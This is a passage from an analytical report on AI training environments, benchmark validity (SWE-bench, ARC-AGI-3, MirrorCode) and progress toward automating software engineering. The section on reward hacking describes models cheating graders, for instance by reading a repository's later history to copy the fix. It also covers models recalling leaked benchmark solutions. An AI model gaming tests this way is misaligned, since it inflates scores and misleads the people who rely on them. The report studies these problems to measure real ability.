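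All four models did better on 2,500 problems from the 50 unseen environments with each larger collection of training environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of practice problems cannot explain the difference, and the variety of environments must have helped.

However, some of the unseen environments were similar to training ones. The test set included a logic puzzle called Skyscraper, and the collection of 256 included a variant called Skyscraper Sum. Another test task asked for the network with the lowest total weight connecting a set of points, and the larger collection included a task about counting such networks. Neither of these related tasks was in the collection of 16. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from training on tasks similar to the test tasks, rather than from a more general ability to reason.

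Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to tasks less like the training environments. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six outside tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points after about 1,100 hours of processor time. Continuing the original training for 3,600 hours added only 0.49 points. New environments therefore used computing power much more efficiently than further practice on old problems, but the gain was still small. The model also worked without tools, so the experiment is weak evidence about office work.

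Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested more environments, and more realistic ones, in *Agent-World*. AI agents collected data from the web and built 1,978 environments around it, with almost 20,000 tools. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on increasing numbers of these environments and measured it on four outside tests. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments.

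This is the most encouraging published curve, but it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The model was first trained to imitate 40,000 attempts by a stronger model from ByteDance. The starting score of 18.4% matches that of the unmodified Qwen3-8B, so the rise includes any gain from imitation. Web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%, also accounts for half of the average gain.

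The results on the full test suites are uneven. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, and MCP-Mark tests how well it completes tasks in real tools such as GitHub and Notion.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | After *Agent-World* training |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, average | 26.2% | 61.8% |
| BFCL, average | 40.4% | 51.4% |
| BFCL, older set of simple function calls | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| MCP-Mark, average | 2.4% | 8.9% |
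| MCP-Mark, controlling a web browser | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The 8-billion-parameter model became much better at customer service, slightly worse at simple function calls and no better at controlling a browser. GPT-5.2 scored well above both this model and the 14-billion-parameter version on all three test suites, although the paper's abstract describes its models as beating strong proprietary ones.

Dong and colleagues also tested models from rival projects. The 8-billion-parameter model from *Agent World Model*, trained on 526 generated environments, beat Qwen3-8B by about 8 points on τ²-bench but did no better on the other two suites. The number of environments therefore does not reliably predict how much a model will gain.

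*EnvFactory* (2026) used far fewer environments, training three Qwen3 models on 50, 75 and 85, and scores on multi-step function calls rose with each increase. The paper describes diminishing returns because scores rose more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. But the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so one would expect a smaller gain even if every environment were equally useful.

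Nearly all these models are tiny compared with those of leading laboratories. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a rare experiment on a large model. DeepSeek took a version that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and used that method to train it only on 4,417 tasks from the company's 1,827 generated environments. One task was to plan a three-day trip without repeating a restaurant, within a budget that depended on the hotel's price. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and a third tool-use test, although it had not trained on any of their environments during reinforcement learning. An earlier DeepSeek model, whose reinforcement learning covered only search and programming, showed no such improvement.

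This is good evidence that transfer to new environments of a known kind also happens in large models, and a negative result for transfer from programming and search to other tool use. However, the experiment varied the kinds of environment but not the number, and DeepSeek published the results only as curves.

### How far do the gains reach?

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) measured how transfer weakens as new environments differ more from those used in training. It generated families of environments with hidden rules that a model had to discover by probing. After training, the average score rose by 0.56 on the families used in training and by 0.63 on new families of a similar type. It rose by only 0.24 on families that called for a different sort of decision and by 0.16 on families that limited how much the model could probe.

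The same model then took three outside tests with unfamiliar interfaces. It gained 2.84 points on a set of function-calling tests, and its travel plans improved from 0.700 to 0.794 on a quality scale. In a long simulation of running a shop, its average result was 3.4 times the original model's, though each model had only five runs. These gains suggest that some of what the model learned applies outside its training environments.

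Carrying skills over to a new occupation is harder than carrying them over to new tools, because a new job also requires new knowledge and has different standards of good work. The closest evidence comes from programming tests. Dong and colleagues' model improved on several of them after training on a broad mixture of tool-use environments. In the same comparison, a model from *EnvScaler* had improved at tool use but did worse than the original Qwen3-8B on two programming tests. Training on a broad mixture of environments may therefore carry over to a different profession, but getting better at tool use doesn't guarantee it.

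People in the industry report similar limits. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well, but gave no measurements. Another interviewee thought that mathematics "might be shrinking" as a share of the market. This suggests that buyers no longer expect training on mathematics to improve everything else, though it may still be useful.

Developers also keep building training material for specific kinds of work. The *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* team turns failures that employees report into new environments based on real workflows. To move beyond the semiconductor industry, the *Micius-Flash* team generated new training data for game development. These choices are only weak evidence against transfer, since targeted training can be worthwhile even if a model would have learned part of the skill without it.

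Researchers could test directly whether training carries over to new occupations by using the *GraphForge* collection, which covers 246 of them. They could set aside 50 occupations, train models on 10, 50 and all 196 of the others with equal computing power, and compare how well the models do on the 50 set aside. They would have to set aside whole groups of related jobs, because a model trained on bookkeepers' tasks would have an unfair advantage on accountants' tasks.

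### Do models learn new skills or use old ones better?

A higher score can mean that a model has learned a new skill, that it uses a skill from pre-training more reliably, or that it has got used to the format of the tools. If environments mainly bring out existing skills, the gains will run out once the model uses those skills reliably, and further progress will need better pre-training. Buying more environments could keep helping for much longer if models learn new skills from them.

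One way to tell the difference is to give the original model many attempts. If its chance of success is *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (its pass@100). If training raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but its pass@100 hardly changes because it could already find the solution occasionally. A rise from zero successes in thousands of attempts would be better evidence of a new skill.

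Laboratories select tasks in a way that favours skills a model already has. DeepSeek kept a generated task only if its model succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. A model may still learn new skills from such tasks. For example, it may become reliable at two simple steps and then combine them to solve a problem it could never solve before.

Results in SciWorld show how much the starting model matters. Liu and colleagues' Llama model still scored near zero there after extensive reinforcement learning, and improved only after they showed it expert demonstrations. The Qwen models in *AgentGym-RL* improved greatly in the same environment without demonstrations. The two projects differed in other ways, but a likely explanation is that the Qwen models occasionally succeeded from the start, so training had something to reinforce.

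Some evidence suggests that training in varied environments broadens what a model can do. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B either on 25,000 real programming problems or on 20,000 synthetic ones spread over four environments. The model trained in four environments had a higher pass@10 on programming, meaning it solved more problems at least once in ten attempts, and did better on external mathematics tests. If training had only made the model more reliably repeat the solutions it already produced most often, pass@10 would probably have improved less. But ten attempts are too few to rule out that the original model could have found the same solutions in a thousand.

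Familiarity with formats probably explains part of the gains on tool-use tests. DeepSeek's generated environments and its three tests all require a model to call functions and read the results, so some of the improvement may come from making fewer mistakes in the calls. Format also mattered in the BabyAI result, where a model that had got used to one format failed in another. Familiarity with tools can't explain the gains in *RLVE*, which involved no tools, and it is a poor explanation for the gains on unfamiliar interfaces in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*.

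Researchers could measure this effect by keeping the tasks the same and changing the harness, the software that passes a model's actions to its tools and returns the results. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that projects often add tasks and environments but keep a single harness, and proposes varying the harness during training. If familiarity is a large part of the benefit, using several harnesses would be a much cheaper way to get it than buying thousands of environments.

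Employers have little reason to care whether training taught a model a new skill or made an existing one more reliable. A model that used to reconcile accounts correctly one time in twenty and now does so reliably can save as much labour as one that has just learned how. The distinction matters more to a laboratory deciding whether to spend its next billion dollars on environments or on a better pre-trained model.

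### Can anyone extrapolate from these curves?

No curve described here supports a forecast of general working ability. The *Agent-World* curve is the best candidate for extrapolation because it covers the widest range. On the generous assumption that its entire gain of 20.1 points came from increasing the number of environments from 10 to 1,978, or about 7.6 doublings, each doubling added about 2.6 points. At that rate, raising the average from 38.5% to 90% would take about 1.5 billion environments. The true number is probably higher, because the gains were already shrinking after 500.

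This calculation gives reason to distrust the extrapolation, but it doesn't show that environments can't work. The curve describes one small model. In Dong and colleagues' evaluation, the much larger Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 71% on the same four tests, and part of that lead may come from training in environments. Larger models might also transfer more from each environment. Xi and colleagues found almost no difference between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but that range is far too narrow to rule this out.

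There is also no known way to convert these scores into a measure of how much of a job a model can do. A model that scores 90% at serving simulated airline customers may still be unable to do the rest of an airline employee's job. The comparison with GPT-3 would be much stronger if published results showed that, with the same amount of computing power, each tenfold increase in the variety of environments improved performance in occupations absent from training. The leading laboratories may have run such experiments privately, but the published experiments support only the claim that training in varied environments prepares a model for similar environments better than training in a narrow set does.

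## Does training modelled on benchmarks produce skills that show only in tests?

Critics suspect that builders often copy benchmarks when they design environments. If they are right, and training mainly prepares a model for similar environments, a laboratory could buy thousands of environments and get a model that passes tests of programming or office work without being much better at either.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, raised this possibility in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview. He was trying to explain why models do so well on hard tests while their economic impact lags far behind. A model asked to fix a bug, for example, may introduce a second one and then, when told about it, bring back the first. Laboratories didn't have to choose their data for pre-training because they used all of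 it, but for reinforcement learning they have to decide which environments to build. Sutskever thinks teams inadvertently take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on at release. If models also generalize poorly, high scores will not carry over to real work.

Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever argued that models resemble the first student because laboratories collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. But the second student does better because of talent they had before the 100 hours, not because they practised less. The analogy therefore shows that a high score is weaker evidence of talent after heavy practice, but it doesn't show that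 the practice did any harm.

Sutskever's account of what teams do rests partly on hearsay, and his company is betting on new research rather than on scaling up current methods. But Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, made much the same complaint a month later. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he argued that laboratories inevitably build environments close to the benchmarks, and he called training on the test set "a new art form".

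### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of this algorithmic progress comes from better data, which laboratories pay experts to produce for specific capabilities. The main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 although Millidge considers their designs practically identical. Millidge compares the two models to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth and a child who has wandered in from the jungle. The drilled child will do much better on the exam, even if the two have the same aptitude and it has never seen the questions.

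Millidge admits to offering little detailed evidence, and Qwen3 also had more data. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* seems to contradict Millidge, attributing 91% of estimated efficiency gains to two changes in method: the switch to the Transformer design and a better balance between model size and data. But these changes date from 2017 and 2022, while Millidge mainly describes the three years or so before August 2025, so both could be right.

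Millidge proposes training 2022 and 2025 model designs on both 2022 and 2025 data, with equal computing power, to measure how much of the gains come from the data. The experiment would show whether the resulting skills are narrow only if the researchers also used tests that the 2025 data did not target.

### Why would environments come to resemble tests?

Like a benchmark, an environment with its tasks consists of a setting, instructions and graders. In *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026), Mechanize treats the two as "essentially interchangeable". A builder can therefore model an environment on a benchmark. Barber and Denain note that Prime Intellect's bounties for new environments included some based on prominent benchmarks. One of their interviewees thought the people who create widely used benchmarks were probably the best at creating training tasks.

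Buyers may strengthen this tendency. An easy way to judge an environment is to train a model in it and see whether the model's benchmark score rises. Mercor promoted its tasks with such a result. If laboratories choose suppliers this way, the suppliers whose tasks most resemble the benchmark will get the orders, even if nobody intends to train for the test. This is plausible but undocumented. The people Barber and Denain interviewed talked about reward hacking and difficulty, not benchmark gains.

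Ease of grading also affects what models learn. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories focus heavily on what is valuable and "what is quantifiable". A researcher pointed out that many programs can pass the same tests although some are better designed. If the grader only runs the tests, training does not favour the better designs.

Keeping the test questions secret offers only partial protection. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how a laboratory could have a model generate puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few of the secret ones would be truly new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not laboratories intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours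 in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. That shows the model's training included a lot of related material, but not that anyone trained it on puzzles made to resemble the benchmark's.

### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, with solutions graded by hidden tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examines whether passing solutions would be good enough for the projects themselves.

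METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. The changes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although the projects had accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

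Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

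The models had only one try, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a change after feedback. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do acceptable work, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But the maintainers ignored the lack of new tests in the models' changes, which made the review more lenient.

This study is good evidence that test scores overstated usefulness, but weaker evidence for Sutskever's explanation. Tests that ignore code quality would overstate the usefulness of any model, even one that had never trained on anything similar. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the benchmark's tests do not measure. That is hard to explain if training only taught the models to pass such tests.

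METR found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores. *Are LLMs not getting better*, a reanalysis, argues that a flat line fits the acceptance rates best, so models had not become better at programming for over a year. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion. In early 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down, although the best models could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed developers up. The estimate is unreliable because some developers declined to take part or left out some of their work, but METR thinks this hid part of the speed-up. The models' usefulness did rise, though it seems to have lagged behind their test scores.

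### What was wrong with SWE-bench Verified?

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts screen an older collection for unfair problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of those audited, was that the tests required details the instruction did not mention. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the instruction had not requested.

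These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate that 5–10% were flawed. A model that solved every other problem but none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to show real improvement.

Leaked solutions push scores in the opposite direction. The problems and their fixes are public, and laboratories train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each problem to test what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new code and its line numbers. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model remembered, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 percentage points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible without such knowledge.

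OpenAI recommended switching to the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Automated investigators supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

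A score of 80.3% means the model failed only about 144 tasks. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks that the automated review found. Overly lenient tests can explain only about 30 of these passes, because the review found that fault in just 4.1% of the benchmark. In the other 26 or more, the model passed even though the tests were too strict or the instructions were vague or misleading. It may have remembered the solution, guessed what the tests required or inferred the solution from the surrounding code. Only the ability to infer it from the code would help a programmer on a new project.

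### How much does reward hacking inflate scores?

Reward hacking can raise scores without teaching a model even a narrow version of the intended skill. Suppose a builder copies a code repository but leaves its later history in the folder. The model can then look up the programmer's fix instead of working one out. If training rewards this, the model will probably try the same trick on any benchmark with the same weakness. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned about this trick, and Barber and Denain point to a case of a model using it on SWE-bench Verified.

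If a model honestly solves half the tasks in a benchmark and learns to cheat on a fifth of the rest, its score rises from 50% to 60% although it is no better at the work. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the size of this effect. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to achieve. Barber and Denain also report that models had come to hack less over the previous year, so the problem may be shrinking, though buyers still worry about it.

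### Can benchmarks understate what models can do?

Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that public benchmarks often make frontier models look worse than they are. They write that many users noticed large improvements between recent generations of models, while some scores on APEX-SWE, a programming benchmark, stayed flat or fell. When Mechanize worked hard to grade similarly complex tasks fairly, frontier models did quite well. Its example of careful grading is a task to build a games console emulator. Mechanize sells such grading, so it benefits if buyers distrust cheaper tests, but OpenAI's audits independently confirm that many tests reject correct work. Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that benchmarks sometimes overstate ability, because solutions leak and models can cheat some graders.

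Training for a test can also build useful skills. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs that people needed to fix, so a model that gets better at fixing similar bugs has learned something valuable. Millidge accepts this point. In the exam analogy, the jungle child is better at jungle skills, but few people want to pay for those. Millidge objects to the cost of covering every human skill this way, and to the idea that doing so would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

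*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that reasoning models can reliably automate an area of work if pre-training covered the relevant knowledge and a grader can check the results. However, somebody has to pay to collect the knowledge and build the graders for each area. This supports the coverage argument for buying environments and counts against the generalization argument.

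Patel suggested two possible responses to Sutskever. If models that excel at programming contests lack good judgement about real software, laboratories could add environments that reward such judgement, or look for a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve elsewhere. Buying better environments makes sense if skills stay narrow but the number worth teaching is manageable.

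### What do the scores on ARC-AGI-3 show?

A new kind of test is useful because laboratories have had no chance to prepare for it. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of simple puzzle games on a grid. Players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves, and people with no preparation could solve every game. The score depends on efficiency, so a model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline to complete a level gets a quarter of the credit. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which the foundation deliberately made harder and different.

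| When reported | System | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | ARC Prize's | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Tufa Labs, winner of the open competition | Competition | 72.56% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

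The 62.7% figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the 99.9% figure from Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), and the December results from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

Constantin's title exaggerates the role of the harness, since most of the rise in scores since March remains under ARC Prize's own setup. But the setup clearly matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. The model completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first under the official setup. Low scores can therefore partly reflect a model's inability to keep track of its earlier reasoning during the test.

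The optimistic reading is that models became much better at working out unfamiliar rules. The private games differ from the public ones, so memorising the public games would not be enough. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of language models, called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

A sceptic would say that six months gave laboratories time to train on large numbers of similar games. The foundation itself warned about this, and nobody can tell from its scores whether a laboratory did it. In the competition, a system built specifically for these games did well on private ones, so a high score doesn't require general ability. Results on the public games are even less informative. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on them, but warns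 that the models may have seen the games in training.

### What would distinguish drilling from real ability?

A laboratory could take two copies of the same model and train only one of them in environments modelled on a benchmark. It would then test both on the benchmark and on new work of the same kind, which people had written after the training ended and in a different format. The people who needed the work would judge the results. The key figure would be:

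share of the gain that carries over = gain on the new work ÷ gain on the benchmark

Suppose the training raises a model's benchmark score from 40% to 70%. If the share of its new work that people accept rises from 20% to 23%, only a tenth of the gain carries over, which would support Sutskever's charge. If that share rises from 20% to 47%, nine-tenths carries over, and the model has learned something useful even though its acceptance rate is well below its benchmark score. METR's study could not measure how much carries over, because it compared different models rather than two copies of one model that differed only in this training.

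Outsiders could run a simpler check on GPT-6 Astra by testing the unchanged model on a kind of puzzle invented after its release, with a harness that lets it keep its notes. If it did about as well as people on its first try, practice on lookalikes of ARC-AGI-3 would be a poor explanation for its earlier score. If it scored a few percent on puzzles that people found easy, such practice would be the likelier explanation.

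## Has software engineering been automated?

By late 2026, AI agents could write large programs from a precise specification with almost no help. They had not taken over the job of software engineer, which also involves deciding what to build, keeping old programs working and taking responsibility for failures.

### Why should software be the easiest job to automate?

Programmers have been publishing their code and its tests for decades, so pipelines can turn them into training tasks for a few cents each. Realistic coding environments are also easy to build, because engineers really do work with a folder of code, a compiler and some tests, whereas a builder who copies Slack has to imitate the product.

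Engineers often build these environments, so they can judge solutions themselves. Laboratories also strongly want better coding models, both to sell and to speed up their own research. Yang and colleagues at Mechanize expect automating software engineering to be one of the most valuable uses of language models.

If environments can't automate software engineering, they probably won't automate jobs that lack its advantages. Success in software would be weaker evidence about other jobs, because those advantages might explain it.

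### Can a model build a whole program?

Many coding benchmarks consist of small fixes, which a model can be good at without being able to plan a large program. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests that planning ability. As in replication training, the model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools.

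The model works offline with the documentation and some sample tests. It can also run the original program on any input and get the output. The grader runs the model's version on hundreds or thousands of inputs, and every output must match the original's exactly. According to Epoch AI, the model doesn't have access to about a third of these tests while it works, so it can't pass by storing a table of answers. The original program isn't available during grading, so the model's version can't call it.

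The best-known result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, the engineer would cost $8,000 to $68,000, or roughly 30 to 270 times as much. The model technically failed, because the benchmark counts a program as solved only if every test passes. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing one unusual case in a command for handling dates. Few employers would care about that case.

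The original programs are open source, so their code may have been in the models' pre-training data. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on others that they seemed to have memorized. Memorization therefore can't explain all of the success, though it may have helped.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, ahead of GPT-5.5, with 56% of tasks solved. That score probably comes from the original version of the test, which used all 25 programs. Epoch AI's leaderboard now drops the small programs and has each model rebuild the other 15 in two programming languages, three times each. An attempt can use up to ten billion tokens and seven days, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Epoch AI says the benchmark is not fully solved.

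*MirrorCode*'s budgets are unusually large. A model worked on one of its largest tasks for 19 days at a cost of $2,600, while many coding benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per attempt, even for work that would take a person weeks. Some of the apparent progress on long projects may therefore come from evaluators paying for longer attempts.

In Mechanize's GBA Eval, an agent also has to write a large program. The program is an emulator, software that imitates the Game Boy Advance console well enough to run its games. The console has no clock or other source of randomness, so a game plays out the same way whenever the player presses the same buttons at the same times. This makes the emulator easier to grade.

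Yang and colleagues use this property to grade the emulator frame by frame. They record a sequence of button presses that gets through, say, the first few levels of a game. The grader feeds the same presses to the agent's emulator and to Mesen2, an accurate open-source emulator, and compares the two pictures at every frame. If the agent's emulator shows the title screen correctly but runs slightly too fast, its pictures will soon stop matching Mesen2's. According to Epoch AI, these replays make up most of the overall score, and tests of hardware behaviour and sound make up the rest.

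GBA Eval is an excellent example of a fair grader, but it covers a narrow kind of work. Yang and colleagues warn that a model's ranking on it may not match its general ability in software engineering, and that measuring this ability would also require tests of debugging and of work in large existing programs. They also describe GBA Eval as similar to the environments that Mechanize makes for leading laboratories, so some of the models tested may have practised on tasks like it.

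In both benchmarks, somebody has already decided exactly what the program should do. SWE-Marathon instead gives agents realistic tasks in code repositories and a very long time to finish them. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 26% on its first attempt (Doroshenko, *AI Benchmark Digest*, June 2026), less than half of the 56% on *MirrorCode*. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a long project is plausibly easier for a model when it starts from nothing than when it has to fit its work into a program that other people wrote.

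### How long are the tasks that models can complete?

METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length at which a model should succeed half the time. To find it, METR pays skilled programmers to do the tasks, has the model attempt each one six times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

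chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and *h* is 40 hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. An employer who needs reliable work should pay more attention to the task lengths at these higher success rates than to the 50% horizon.

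| Estimate published | Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | Faisal, citing The Information |

Progress has been faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, she thought this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase each year.

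The individual estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new METR update, added much longer tasks. The last row of the table therefore uses a different set of tasks from the others.

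Two outside analyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a large systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Since both are tenfold increases, a steady doubling time doesn't guarantee steady progress in ability.

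Even a perfect measurement would not mean that a model with a 40-hour horizon could replace an employee for a week. The programmers METR times are new to each project, so they take longer than someone who already knows the code. METR also notes that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR's researchers judged models' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, performance dropped substantially.

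The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Designing good tests is part of a software engineer's job, so this failure is more relevant here than the models' weak results at scoring philosophical arguments.

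### What happens when engineers use AI at work?

Engineers' impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR allowed 16 experienced open-source developers to use AI on some of their tasks but not on others. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's later work suggests that newer models save time, but doesn't establish how much.

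Use has grown greatly since then. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written partly by OpenAI staff, examines the use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Almost everyone at OpenAI used it. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the number of tokens the median OpenAI researcher generated each month grew more than fiftyfold. Among individual users in general, the share who asked at least once for work that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. These figures show that people trust agents with bigger jobs, but they don't measure how often the agents finish them. The increase in tokens could also come from longer reasoning or several agents working on the same problem.

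OpenAI has also published some evidence on results. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) described in more detail where the company's agents do well and badly.

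The November figures were less favorable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models). Both announcements could be accurate, since an agent may finish a three-day task when a researcher corrects its mistakes and still fail many three-hour tasks alone. Making those corrections is part of the job, so automating the job would mean removing the need for them.

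OpenAI's heaviest users nevertheless find agents very valuable. Udinmwen reports computing bills of up to $23,000 a day for a single researcher, about what an engineer paid $100 an hour would earn in 29 days. A company would be unlikely to allow this if the agents produced nothing of value, but this is an extreme case, and OpenAI pays less for computing power than its customers do.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. It compares those figures with time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. For the same models at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Another comparison, of the best models of September 2026, put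 the extrapolated horizon at 26.7 hours and OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference.

Twelve minutes probably understates the models' ability. Nobody could fulfil some of the real requests, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible or hopelessly unclear, no model can reach 80% reliability at any task length. Naam also compares real research tasks inside the companies with an extrapolation from benchmarks, so the exact ratios depend on several uncertain steps. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap, and employers have to deal with unclear requests too.

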